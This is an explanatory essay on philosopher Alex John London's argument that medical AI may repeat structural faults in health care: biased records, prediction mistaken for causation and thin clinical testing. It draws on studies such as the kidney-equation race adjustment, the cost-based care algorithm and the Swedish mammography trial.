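# Alex John London on whether medical AI overcomes or repeats the structural problems of health care

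## What does London say stands between AI and better health care?

Alex John London is a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University who works on the ethics of medical research and new technology. In May 2022 he published a short article, *Artificial intelligence in medicine*, in the journal *Cell Reports Medicine*. London (2022) accepts that AI could make care safer, more effective and less wasteful, but argues that it will do so only if it overcomes faults in medicine that are much older than the software. By AI he mostly means systems that learn statistical patterns from past patient data. When he wrote, the most mature of these systems either classified cases, such as whether a photograph of a retina shows disease, or predicted outcomes, such as which current patients will do badly if their care continues as usual.

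The article is a perspective, meaning an argued opinion. London reports no new data and reasons from published studies. This method works well for showing that something can go wrong and explaining why to expect it to happen again, but poorly for showing how often it happens, because London picked the examples.

London came to AI from research ethics, the study of when and how it is acceptable to experiment on people. His official Carnegie Mellon University biography, *Alex John London*, lists more than a decade of work on the rules for such experiments, including advice on the 2013 revision of the Declaration of Helsinki, an international code for medical research. From 2019 to 2025 he sat on the World Health Organization's expert group on the ethics and governance of AI for health. The group published general guidance in 2021 and, in 2024, guidance on large multi-modal models, which handle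 images as well as text. His background shows in the article, where he treats an AI tool much as he would a new drug, as something whose benefit somebody still has to demonstrate.

### The duty to learn

London opens with what he calls a paradox. The defining duty of the clinical professions is to use medical knowledge and skill for the good of the patient, but that knowledge is incomplete and hard to improve in a busy clinic. A doctor who relies on experience and good intentions can therefore give a treatment that does nothing or does harm. London argues that where medical knowledge is uncertain, the duty to care for patients requires finding out what works. The rest of the article builds on this duty to learn.

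London used the example of a headache to explain why doctors can't simply learn on the job. He gave it in *Scientific Research for the Common Good with Alex John London, PhD*, an interview released on 25 March 2026 by *Research Ethics Reimagined*, the podcast of PRIM&R, a research-ethics organisation on whose board he sits. If you take a pill and your headache goes away, you can't tell from your own recovery whether it would have gone away without the pill. This is why researchers use randomised trials, which assign patients, or whole clinics, by chance to different kinds of care.

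In the interview, London recalled the first COVID-19 studies of hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug. They had poor controls and gave misleading results. Doctors then used the drug widely although it did not work, which made it harder to run trials of more promising treatments. In *For the Common Good*, his book on the foundations of research ethics, London (2022) holds up the British RECOVERY trial as a better model. It quickly identified COVID-19 treatments that did not work, and hospitals around the world changed their practice because of its results.

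London argues that a trial need not ask anyone to accept worse care. This is his reply to the worry that a duty to learn turns patients into raw material, a fear behind much of research ethics. When experts disagree about the best treatment, researchers can assign each participant to an option that at least a reasonable minority of those experts would recommend. London also rejects some ethicists' comparison of research to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by leaving the burden of cooperation to the others. He prefers the stag hunt, where hunters can bring down a stag only together and joining in makes sense if enough others join. By this comparison, taking part in a study is reasonable only if the study gets finished and somebody learns something from it. London concedes that many studies never recruit enough people.

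### Learning health systems and social value

A clinician cannot fulfil a duty like this alone, because trials need money, shared records and colleagues willing to follow a protocol. In the book, London therefore places the main obligation on society and describes research as a division of labour among governments, companies, hospitals, scientists and participants. The article connects this to the existing idea of a learning health system, in which giving care also produces reliable knowledge that clinicians and managers use to improve care.

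The idea took shape at a workshop held in July 2006 by the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body. Its summary of the discussions, *The Learning Healthcare System* (2007), put American health spending at about $2 trillion a year, of which a third or more might be wasted. About 0.1 per cent went on finding out what works best. One success story at the workshop came from the health organisation Kaiser Permanente, where researchers used its own prescription and patient records to link the painkiller Vioxx to heart attacks. Their finding contributed to the manufacturer's decision to withdraw the drug.

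Participants at the workshop complained that randomised trials take too long, cost too much and often fail to generalise, and they hoped that electronic records would take over some of the work. London shares their goal but has less faith in this method. He wants health systems to run more trials inside ordinary care, and he tells enthusiasts to give up on replacing older research methods with AI. The two positions are closer than they sound, because speakers at the workshop also argued for practical trials in everyday clinics. The Vioxx case supports the participants' hope, since routine records revealed a serious harm, but many people were already taking the drug. London's harder cases concern new ways of organising or delivering care, which have no records yet.

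London names three aims that a health system's learning should serve. The system should be effective, meaning good at preventing, diagnosing and treating illness and injury; efficient, meaning that it does this quickly and with few resources; and equitable, meaning that it does this for the whole range of people who depend on it. All three appear in a list of six aims that the Institute of Medicine drew up in 2001. The 2013 wording of the official definition of a learning health system named continuous improvement and innovation, but not equity. The version now in use at the National Academy of Medicine, the Institute's successor, names equity as well (McGinnis, Fineberg and Dzau, 2024, *Shared Commitments for Health and Health Care*).

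In the book, London derives the three aims from a theory of justice. People have different plans for their lives, but they all have an interest in being able to form and pursue them, and sickness threatens that interest. A just society therefore owes its members health institutions that work. Good intentions do not meet this obligation, because an institution that lacks the relevant knowledge still fails its patients. Resources are limited, so waste in one place means unmet need in another. And since everyone has an equal claim on these institutions, it is not enough for them to serve most people well. Research is needed because many of the questions these institutions face are causal ones that only careful testing on people can settle.

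London therefore judges medical AI by what research ethicists call social value, the capacity of research to help health systems meet people's important health needs. Papers, grants and citations do not count towards it. London holds that a project has a strong claim to social value if it improves a health system on one or more of the three aims, but does not say how to judge a tool that improves one aim and damages another. AI could easily do this, since software that speeds up a clinic for most of its patients may work badly for a group that is barely represented in the training data.

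Douglas MacKay raises a related objection in *Review of For the Common Good*. He admires the book and is largely persuaded by it, but he points out that funders have scarce money and must rank studies, and that London offers no detailed way to do so. Always putting the worst-off first can use up the whole budget on a few very expensive needs, while maximising total benefit can leave the worst-off without help. MacKay suspects that London will need to give total benefit some weight after all. The objection doesn't refute the idea of social value, but it does mean that "work on what matters most to patients" gives an AI developer less guidance than it first appears to.

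### The thesis and the three fears

London's central claim is that some of the faults people want AI to cure are already present in the data AI systems learn from, the practices that shape their development, and the settings where clinicians will have to use them. He calls these faults structural. They lie in the way people organise, pay for or study health care, and no single clinician or developer can correct them. Medical records, for instance, often serve billing better than science. A more capable algorithm does little to fix that, and it does little for the patients it identifies if the hospital has no effective treatment to offer them.

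London thinks that without thoughtful reforms, AI could have three unintended consequences. First, it might increase unwarranted variation, which means differences in care that aren't explained by patients' needs, their preferences, or good evidence. Reducing such variation is one of the main reasons for wanting a learning health system. But if many teams build rival tools for the same task, and each hospital improvises its own response to its tool's predictions, patients with the same condition will still get different care without good reason.

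He also fears that AI might make it harder to ensure that innovation has much social value. Researchers who start from whatever large dataset is available will tend to ask questions they can answer with it, which may not be the ones whose answers would help patients most. A field can produce many papers this way with very little benefit to patients.

London also fears that AI might shift effort and money around the clinic without making patients healthier or the system more effective, efficient or equitable. He gives no specific example, but a hospital could buy a model that flags patients who are likely to be readmitted, and take nurses off the wards to telephone them. If the calls make no difference, the hospital has spent money and left fewer nurses on the wards for no benefit.

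In his introduction, London says only that each consequence "might" follow. He later makes a stronger claim about the first, writing that using current AI systems to change care, rather than just to forecast its results, is likely to spread unwarranted variation. He does expect good results from software that screens for diabetic eye disease and sends patients sooner to treatment that doctors already know works. This exception makes his argument easier to test. A warning that holds only "without reforms" is otherwise hard to refute, because any improvement in care can be credited to reforms, while a lack of improvement seems to confirm the warning. The best tests are cases where AI does more than speed up access to a proven treatment and where there has been little reform around it.

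London calls AI "neither autonomous nor exceptional". It is not autonomous, he says, because it cannot decide which questions to pursue, whether a dataset is fit for its purpose, which ways of training and testing promote accuracy and fairness, or how to fit a tool into clinical work so that the work gets more efficient. It is not exceptional because, like every other tool in medicine, it does good only if many people make the right decisions about it. Each of those people responds to local incentives. In the interview he gave some examples of these incentives. Academics need papers and promotion, drug companies have limited time before their patents expire, and some trial volunteers want a cure while others want the fee. His example of a rule that aligns such interests is American drug approval. A company cannot sell its drug until it has shown that the drug is safe and works, so it has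 an interest in finding out.

The first half of the slogan is less secure than the second because it describes what AI systems could do in 2022, which technical progress can change. A system that could judge for itself whether a dataset suits a question would already weaken the first half. The second half would still hold, because someone would have to choose the system, pay for it and act on its advice under the same incentives as before.

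London still expects AI to play a valuable part in helping health systems learn, and he says in the article that he is not a techno-pessimist. In the interview he said he likes playing with these systems but feels a little robbed, because the hype so far exceeds what they can do that he spends his time lowering people's expectations.

### From 2018 to 2026

London's worries changed between 2018 and 2022. In *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2018), he thought medicine stood at a turning point. AI might improve diagnosis and prediction, or the fears of the public and the professions, including radiologists, might bring on another "AI winter" like the retreat that followed the inflated expectations of the 1980s. The title refers to the American custom in which a groundhog that sees its shadow forecasts six more weeks of winter. By 2022 he was less concerned with fear and more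 critical of misplaced enthusiasm and the way medicine is organised. The book, which his university dates to 2021, supplied the theory of justice behind the three aims.

In June 2024, London told Seattle University's annual conference on ethics and technology that "fancy work on your dataset" would not change structural problems, according to the university's *Tech ethicist on why healthcare isn’t ready for ambitious AI overhaul* (2024). He said it will be "incredibly hard" to get the value people want out of AI until health systems themselves change. This claim is blunter than the one in his article and, taken literally, is hard to reconcile with his own example of the eye-screening software, which can help patients in the health system as it is.

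By the 2026 interview, London's emphasis had shifted again. Asked whether bias was the greatest danger, he said he saw bigger ones. People who worry that a system works well for some groups and badly for others are assuming that it works for somebody, which he thinks is too often taken for granted. He also returned to a famous AI pioneer's prediction, made at least seven years earlier, that radiologists would be gone in five years. London said there are now more radiologists than there were then. He blamed the mistake on a gap in knowledge between people who understand AI and people who understand how uncertain medicine is.

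Carnegie Mellon University's *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* announced a full-day conference for 5 November 2026, under the initiative on ethics and computational technologies that London co-leads. The organisers chose John Halamka as keynote speaker. He is president of the Mayo Clinic Platform, which connects hospitals with the makers of digital tools. The organisers write that AI offers real opportunities, but that inflated expectations have led to doubts about the quality and relevance of the research. They ask the speakers to examine where AI systems have delivered value in medicine and where they have fallen short.

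## Why might AI repeat the failings of the care it learns from?

Most medical AI learns from records that hospitals and researchers made for other purposes. As a result, London thinks, the records give a distorted picture of what patients need, and even accurate predictions made from them often don't show a doctor which action would help.

### What the records leave out

London wants researchers to start with the gaps in knowledge that matter most for patients, rather than choose questions to fit the available datasets. They would then decide what to measure, how often and in how much detail. Clinics would have to change how they collect data, which helps to explain why teams often use the data they already have.

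People with poor access to care are underrepresented in medical databases. London cites genome-wide association studies, which search the DNA of many people for variants associated with a disease. A 2016 count of 2,500 such studies, with 35 million samples, found that 81 per cent of participants were of European ancestry and 3 per cent of African ancestry. The count concerns research participants, so it isn't direct evidence about hospital records, but the danger is the same. A model that works worse for underrepresented groups can widen existing gaps in care, even if it helps everyone a little.

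Even when patients are well represented in the data, their records contain only what someone chose to write down. For example, a billing code entered to get payment for a visit may show little about how the illness progressed. The problem is worse for brain disorders, because doctors understand them so poorly that nobody can be sure which features of a patient to measure.

Records also reflect the attitudes of the people who write them, and a model trained on those records learns these attitudes along with the patients' symptoms. London cites a 2022 analysis by Sun and colleagues of more than 40,000 histories and notes on over 18,000 patients. Black patients had 2.54 times the odds of having at least one negative description in their notes.

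### When disadvantage passes for biology

London worries most about records in which the effects of poverty and discrimination look like natural differences between groups. His clearest example is from kidney medicine. Doctors judge kidneys by how fast they filter the blood. This rate is hard to measure directly, so laboratories estimate it from creatinine, a waste product in the blood, and facts such as age and sex.

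For about two decades the estimate also depended on race. Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026), in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, trace the practice to a 1999 equation, whose developers reasoned that Black people have more muscle on average. That equation raised the estimate for every Black patient by 21 per cent, and a later one by 16 per cent. In the United States, doctors may refer a patient for a transplant once the estimate falls below 20. A White patient with an unadjusted estimate of 18 would qualify, but for a Black patient with the same blood test, age and sex, the extra 16 per cent would bring the estimate to 20.9, and the referral would have to wait until the kidneys got worse.

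London argues that injustice in housing, employment, lending and policing makes people ill, and that medicine has sometimes attributed the resulting illness to differences in baseline biology. He cites an estimate that the kidney equation's race adjustment alone led to the under-treatment of 3.3 million Black Americans, though this figure is projected from national survey data rather than counted from patient records. The equation is simple arithmetic that anyone can inspect. But a model trained on records from when it was in use would absorb the adjustment through the treatment decisions based on it, where it would be much harder to find.

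American medicine has since dropped the adjustment. After ten months, a task force of kidney specialists and patients unanimously recommended an equation that leaves out race, according to the National Kidney Foundation's *Removing Race from Diagnosing Kidney Disease and Addressing Health Inequities*. The national transplant network began requiring race-free estimates in July 2022. From January 2023 it also required transplant centres to find Black patients on their waiting lists who had lost waiting time under the old equation, and to apply to have it restored.

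Obayemi and colleagues followed this up at the largest transplant centre in Illinois. Of 274 Black patients whose cases the centre had to review, 109 got waiting time back, with a mean gain of 2.7 years, and 27 of them had received a kidney by July 2024. Another 104 got nothing because the centre could not find old blood tests that would have proved their claim. Some had probably never had the tests, while others had them at clinics whose records the centre couldn't see. The study shows how gaps in the records can prevent an injustice from being repaired even after everyone has agreed to repair it. It does not show that the poorest lost out, because the patients who gained time and those who didn't were similar in insurance, education and neighbourhood deprivation.

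Williams (2023), in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, disputes that the old equation was a mistake. He argues that it led to the same treatment recommendations for Black and non-Black patients when checked against directly measured kidney function, and that the new equation is projected to remove a diagnosis of kidney disease from 5.51 million non-Black adults. A lower estimate of kidney function can also limit a Black patient's treatment. *Update on the Assessment of GFR in Patients with Cancer* describes a simulation, using data from 340 Black patients in early cancer trials, in which removing the race term raised the number who would need a changed dose or be ineligible for treatment by 61 to 163 per cent, depending on the drug.

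These objections show that deleting a variable does not make an estimate accurate. They are weaker as a defence of using race, because a better measurement is available. *New creatinine- And cystatin C-based equations to estimate GFR without race* (2021) reports that equations combining creatinine with cystatin C, another substance in the blood, were more accurate than race-free equations using either one alone, and left smaller differences between Black and other participants. The task force recommended wider use of cystatin C. This fits London's view of data fairly well, since the improvement came from measuring a second substance.

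Race is also a crude measure of disadvantage. In *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants*, Tang, London and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should look at social determinants, which are conditions people share because of where they live or which institutions they depend on, such as school funding and pollution. The datasets researchers commonly use to test algorithms for fairness often leave out addresses, so researchers can't use them to check for the effects of these conditions.

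Tang and colleagues examined about 54,000 breast-screening records from an American health system that uses one guideline everywhere. White women in the most deprived areas had their first screening more than three years later, on average, than White women in the least deprived areas. A check by race and sex would have put all these women in one group and missed the difference. In a simulation of 10,000 screenings in the poorer areas, adopting the screening ages of the richer areas raised early detections from 1,367 to 1,461, or about 7 per cent. The findings show why an algorithm can pass a test for racial bias and still fail people in poor neighbourhoods, though the team warns that they don't prove which barriers cause the delay.

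### Why more of the same data does not help

A bigger dataset reduces random error, but it can't remove an error that runs through all the records. For instance, hospitals tend to X-ray their sickest patients with portable machines, so an algorithm meant to detect disease can improve its score by detecting which images came from those machines. Ten times as many images from the same hospitals would only strengthen the association, and the algorithm would still fail in a hospital that used its machines differently.

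Treated blood pressure is a subtler case. Suppose a patient's medication changes from day to day and keeps the pressure constant. The drug and the pressure then look unrelated in the data because the treatment works so well. London compares this to driving uphill at a steady speed. The slope and the position of the pedal change but the speed doesn't, so neither seems to affect it. Data on a million more patients, collected in the same way, would give the same false result with greater precision. Readings frequent enough to catch the pressure drifting before the treatment corrects it could reveal the connection, but somebody has to understand the body well enough to know that such readings are needed.

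Statisticians have developed methods for separating causes from associations, and London calls this work promising. But the methods require some prior knowledge of how the system works. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, explain that many different causal models could have produced the same dataset, so researchers usually can't tell which is right from the data alone. They have to add experiments or expert knowledge, and expert knowledge is scarcest in the most uncertain areas of medicine.

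### Why a good prediction need not guide treatment

Even if the data are complete and the predictions are accurate, predicting an outcome is different from knowing how to change it. Statisticians write p(t|m) for the probability of an outcome t among people in whom they observe m, and p(t|do(m)) for the probability of t if someone intervenes to bring about m. A doctor choosing a treatment needs p(t|do(m)), but most medical AI systems in 2022 estimated p(t|m).

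London illustrates the difference with tobacco-stained fingers, which predict lung cancer but don't cause it. Invented numbers show how much the two probabilities can differ. Of 1,000 people, 300 smoke. Of the smokers, 80 per cent have stained fingers, compared with 2 per cent of the non-smokers. Lung cancer later develops in 10 per cent of the smokers and 1 per cent of the non-smokers, whether or not their fingers are stained.

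| Group (invented numbers) | People | Expected cancers | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stained fingers | 254 | 24.1 | 9.5% |
| Clean fingers | 746 | 12.9 | 1.7% |
| Everyone, before any cleaning | 1,000 | 37 | 3.7% |
| Everyone, after cleaning all stained fingers | 1,000 | 37 | 3.7% |

The stains are a good predictor, since people who have them run more than five times the risk of people who don't. But scrubbing everyone's fingers would leave the expected number of cancers at 37, because the same 300 people would still smoke. A hospital that mistook the predictor for a guide to action might expect scrubbing to lower the risk to 1.7 per cent, or about 17 cancers. Scrubbing would also make the stains useless for prediction, because smokers and non-smokers would have equally clean hands. If none of the 1,000 people had ever smoked, the expected number of cancers would be 10.

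The stains could still help a doctor decide whom to examine first. Prediction is useful when it leads patients to care that already works, which is why London approves of screening for diabetic eye disease. He also accepts that a system can learn how to act when it has complete information and fixed rules, as Google's AlphaGo did in the board game Go. AlphaGo could try millions of positions because the effect of every move was certain. Few medical problems are like this, since doctors often don't know all the relevant variables, let alone the laws that connect them.

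### When cost stood in for need

London's main real-world example of this gap comes from *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019). The paper studied a widely used commercial algorithm that helps American health systems choose patients for extra support, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. London mistakenly describes the patients as newly admitted to hospital. The study looked at people in primary care, but the difference doesn't affect his argument.

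The algorithm used a year of insurance claims to predict how much each patient's care would cost the following year. Race was not among its inputs. The health system automatically put patients with scores in the top 3 per cent forward for the programme and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients with their later costs and their actual health.

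Black and White patients with the same algorithm score went on to have almost equal costs. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But at the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. The health system had wrongly assumed that equal cost meant equal need. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other likely barriers to care, including transport, work, mistrust and the way doctors treat Black patients.

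The team then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically selected from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. Doctors could correct the problem, but they corrected very little of it. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those who enrolled, against 18.3 per cent in a simulated random choice among patients with similar scores.

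Changing what the model predicted had a much larger effect. The researchers trained new models on the same kind of data. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7 per cent when it predicted active chronic conditions. The manufacturer confirmed the original bias in its own data on about 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. Predicting a combination of health and cost instead cut this excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

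The study strongly supports London's warning that an accurate prediction can send care to the wrong people. It gives less support to his claim that such problems call for structural reform, because a developer removed most of the measured bias by choosing a better target, although the reduced access to care that caused the bias remained. The new target also kept the assumption that the sickest people will benefit most from the programme. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that health systems assume this to avoid the causal problem of finding the patients who would benefit most. Some of the sickest patients may be too ill for extra appointments to make much difference. To find out, a health system would have to compare similar patients with and without the programme.

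### What language models change

London wrote before chatbots built on general-purpose language models were widely used. He described the AI of the time as often brittle and trained for a single task, without the background knowledge that lets people learn across fields from a few examples. That description no longer fits the leading systems. The same model can now summarise a patient's record, suggest a diagnosis and find faults in a study's design, often without special training for any of these tasks.

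Language models also weaken London's point that AI learns associations without any theory behind them. A model trained on a table of stained fingers and lung cancer has only that association. A language model learns from text in which people have explained what causes what, including reports of randomised trials. If you ask a good one whether scrubbing fingers prevents lung cancer, the answer will be no. Such a model can often give a sensible estimate of a treatment's effects by drawing on experiments researchers have already run on it. It could also warn a developer that cost is a poor measure of need, which undercuts part of London's claim that AI is not autonomous.

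These abilities matter because a lot of bad care consists of failing to give patients treatments that already work, and a system can spot a missed prescription without discovering anything new about causes. London's argument is stronger when a hospital wants to try something new. Suppose it is considering moving nurses from its wards to home visits for people with heart failure, in a combination that no hospital has tried. Neither patient records nor published studies contain the result. A language model can compare similar schemes and suggest a promising version, and London always expected AI to be useful for generating hypotheses. But plausible treatments often fail, as hydroxychloroquine did against COVID-19. Better models may pick better candidates and spare researchers some wasted trials. Researchers could do without trials only where the biology is understood well enough to simulate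 reliably, as Go can be from its rules, and that is still rare for the care of whole patients.

The gaps in the data remain too, because general knowledge cannot recover a blood test that nobody took or show how a drug affects people whom researchers never studied. Language models add a new source of distortion because they learn from medical writing as well as patient data. For two decades that writing presented the kidney adjustment as a fact of biology, and those articles remain alongside newer ones that reject it. The models can also use doctors' notes directly, so the negative descriptions that Sun and colleagues counted can end up in a summary that the next doctor reads.

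## Is medical AI shown to help patients before it is used?

Developers and hospitals can test a medical AI system in several ways, from checks on existing data to trials with patients. The cheapest is retrospective evaluation, which runs the system on data already collected. This shows whether the patterns it learned hold for other patients, if the test data are separate from the training data. During the pandemic they sometimes weren't. London describes collections of COVID-19 images that people added to, renamed and recirculated, so a team could train a model on one collection and unknowingly test it on many of the same images in another.

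External validation tests a model on data from a different place or population. It should catch a model that has learned to recognise one hospital's portable X-ray machines instead of disease. Prospective evaluation follows new patients as they arrive, under a plan fixed in advance, so it includes difficulties that don't show up in old data, such as late blood results. But a system can predict accurately in a working clinic and still leave patients no better off. To find out whether it helps, researchers need a randomised trial that compares care with and without the system. London wants such studies to test the model together with the staff training and procedures around it, because all of these affect the care patients get.

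### How much testing there is

In 2022 London collected figures on how medical AI had been tested. In a Tufts University registry of models that predict heart and artery disease, 58 per cent had never been externally validated. Only about 23 per cent of papers on machine learning in health used more than one dataset, compared with about 80 per cent in computer vision. Of 130 AI devices that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had allowed onto the US market, 126 appeared to have been evaluated only retrospectively, including all 54 high-risk devices.

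He also cites a review of 65 randomised trials, in which two-fifths of the AI prediction tools that had done well in earlier studies brought patients no demonstrable benefit over routine care. A good score on old data therefore doesn't guarantee that a tool will help patients. The review doesn't show that AI is unusually disappointing, since many promising drugs also fail in their final trials, and running a trial that stops hospitals from buying a useless tool fulfils the duty to learn. Some of the trials may also have been too small to detect a modest benefit. But teams mostly run trials on tools they have high hopes for, so the failure rate could be higher among the many tools that never reach a trial.

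The number of devices has grown much faster than the evidence. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) reviewed the FDA's public documents on 903 devices in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*. About 97 per cent had come through the 510(k) route, under which a company must show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, usually without a new trial. The documents mentioned a clinical study for 505 devices. Of these studies, 193 were retrospective, 41 prospective without randomisation and 12 randomised. The documents did not give the design of the other 259.

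Even fewer companies measured what happened to patients. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) found patient outcomes in the summaries of three of 691 devices. The largest count runs to December 2025 and appears in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026). The team could link 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered trial, and only three to a trial whose main measure was an outcome such as death, serious illness or quality of life.

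These counts depend heavily on where the reviewers looked. An earlier team, whose work MedTech Dive reported, used a broad definition of prospective testing and found 148 devices that met it, 22 of them with randomised trials. Abulibdeh and colleagues found trial registrations through links in the FDA's summaries, so they could easily have missed a trial that a university began after clearance. They also had no comparison group of devices without AI. The FDA's list includes whole scanners and software that measures organs, for which a trial counting deaths would make little sense. Three in 1,357 is therefore a poor estimate of how many devices need such a trial and lack one, but even ten times that figure would be only about 2 per cent.

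Recalls of AI devices are weaker evidence of faulty algorithms than they look, because some were for hardware faults. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes a study of 950 AI devices, of which companies had recalled 60, mostly ones without clinical validation. But in the data of Windecker and colleagues, companies had recalled 12 per cent of the devices that included hardware and 2 per cent of those that were purely software. The reasons for recall that Lin and colleagues list include a weak battery and a probe handle that might crack.

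Lin and colleagues also found that about 11 per cent of devices cleared from 2021 onwards came with data on patient outcomes, efficiency or cost, up from 1 per cent before. But the share that reported a safety assessment fell from 37 to 13 per cent.

### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence that AI can pass a demanding test comes from breast screening. In European programmes, two radiologists normally read every mammogram, and radiologists are scarce. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to this double reading or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read each low-risk mammogram, and two read each high-risk one. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that this cut the reading workload by 44 per cent and raised the number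 of cancers found at screening by 29 per cent.

Some of the additional cancers that screening finds may be harmless, so the trial's main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next appointment. These are often aggressive, and a good programme has few of them. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, a ratio of 0.88.

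The trial set out to show that the rate of interval cancers with AI screening was no more than 20 per cent higher than without it. It succeeded, because the 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates ran from 0.65 to 1.18. That range includes 1, which would mean no difference, so the trial did not show that AI prevents interval cancers. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) nevertheless presents the result as a 12 per cent reduction. That figure is based on 82 cancers with AI and 93 without, a difference that chance could easily produce.

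Sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening caught, was 80.5 per cent with AI and 73.8 per cent without, with equally few false alarms. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer turned up later. Some of the other 65 may be cancers that standard screening would have caught at the next round, and finding those earlier would be a real gain. Others may be cancers that would never have harmed anyone, and finding those also raises sensitivity. Reassuringly, sensitivity rose for invasive cancers and not for those still confined to the ducts or lobules, where harmless disease is a bigger worry. The next screening rounds should help to show how many of the extra cancers were harmless.

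The trial used one AI system and one type of mammography machine in one country, with fairly experienced radiologists, and did not record race or ethnicity. It was also too short to show whether fewer women die. Even so, it is a strong success that fits London's argument well. Like his example of eye screening, the software brings patients sooner to treatment that already works. Radiologists stayed in charge of reading the scans, and the researchers tested the whole arrangement, including who read which scans.

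### Skilled models and the people who use them

Language models now do very well on tests of medical reasoning. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) compared OpenAI's o1 with two senior doctors on 76 real cases from a Boston emergency department. At each of three stages, the doctors and the model read the same written information and listed possible diagnoses. Two other doctors scored the lists without being told whether a doctor or the model had written them, and could almost never tell.

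| Exact or very close diagnosis | o1 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On arrival (triage) | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After seeing the emergency doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| On admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model's lead was largest when patients arrived, which is when doctors know least and have to act fast. Much stronger models have since replaced o1, so repeating the test would probably favour AI even more.

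But the study compared written lists, and nobody's treatment depended on them. Emergency doctors also look at the patient, and Brodeur and colleagues note that many emergency decisions concern who needs care first and where to send them, more than the exact diagnosis. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield adds that the study did not examine which patients the model got wrong. The errors might cluster among the elderly or people who speak little English. The study also did not test what doctors do when they have o1's advice. Brodeur and colleagues call for prospective trials to find out.

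A medical AI model can perform well on its own but fail to help the people who use it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 people in Britain to imagine themselves in medical scenarios written by doctors. Some could consult one of three language models, while a control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet searches. Each participant had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

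Given the full scenarios, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. People using the same models named one in fewer than 34.5 per cent, and the control group's odds of doing so were 1.76 times as high as theirs. Part of the gap arose because users left out important information, as they did in the first message of 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, but they also suggested wrong ones, which people often chose. The models' performance on exam questions and with simulated patients did not predict these failures.

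The study tested GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which are all now old, and a newer model may ask better questions. Participants were not ill, so they had less reason to press for details than a frightened patient would have. Even without a human user, the models chose the right course of action only 56.3 per cent of the time, so poor communication explains less of the failure on that measure. The exact percentages will date quickly, but there will still be reason to test a system with its real users, because a developer can't predict their behaviour from the model's score when tested alone.

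Clinicians can also lose the benefit of good advice. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in 16 Kenyan clinics where clinical officers, who have three years of training, do most of the work of doctors. The trial randomly assigned 103 officers to work with or without a language model that checked their notes and offered advice. Among 9,691 patients, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent in the AI group and 2.0 per cent in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of treatment failure were 23 per cent lower with AI, but the estimate was uncertain, with a range from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher.

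The result is stronger evidence against a large benefit than against a small one. The researchers saw fewer failures than they had expected, and they estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest effects on deaths and hospital admissions. The officers with AI did write better notes, with more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans. In a health system that pays according to what the notes record, better notes could cover the cost of such a tool even if patients did not benefit.

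### Why testing stays thin

London blames incentives for much of this. Researchers get credit for papers, and building another model on an existing dataset is quicker than spending years finding out whether an older model helps patients. The result is many models for the same task, most of them barely tested. The pattern seems to have continued with language models. More than 500 observational papers on their use in medicine appeared in 2024, according to *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (2026), which reports one of the rare randomised trials. A 2025 review had found no randomised trials of language models in cardiology.

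Companies have similar reasons to stop early. Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that investors reward a start-up for FDA clearance and that insurers often pay for a cleared device even if no one has shown that it helps. A trial then costs money and might produce unfavorable results. The scarcity of trials fits this argument, but the team did not measure how much each incentive matters. Software also changes fast, so a company may replace the version being tested before the trial's results appear.

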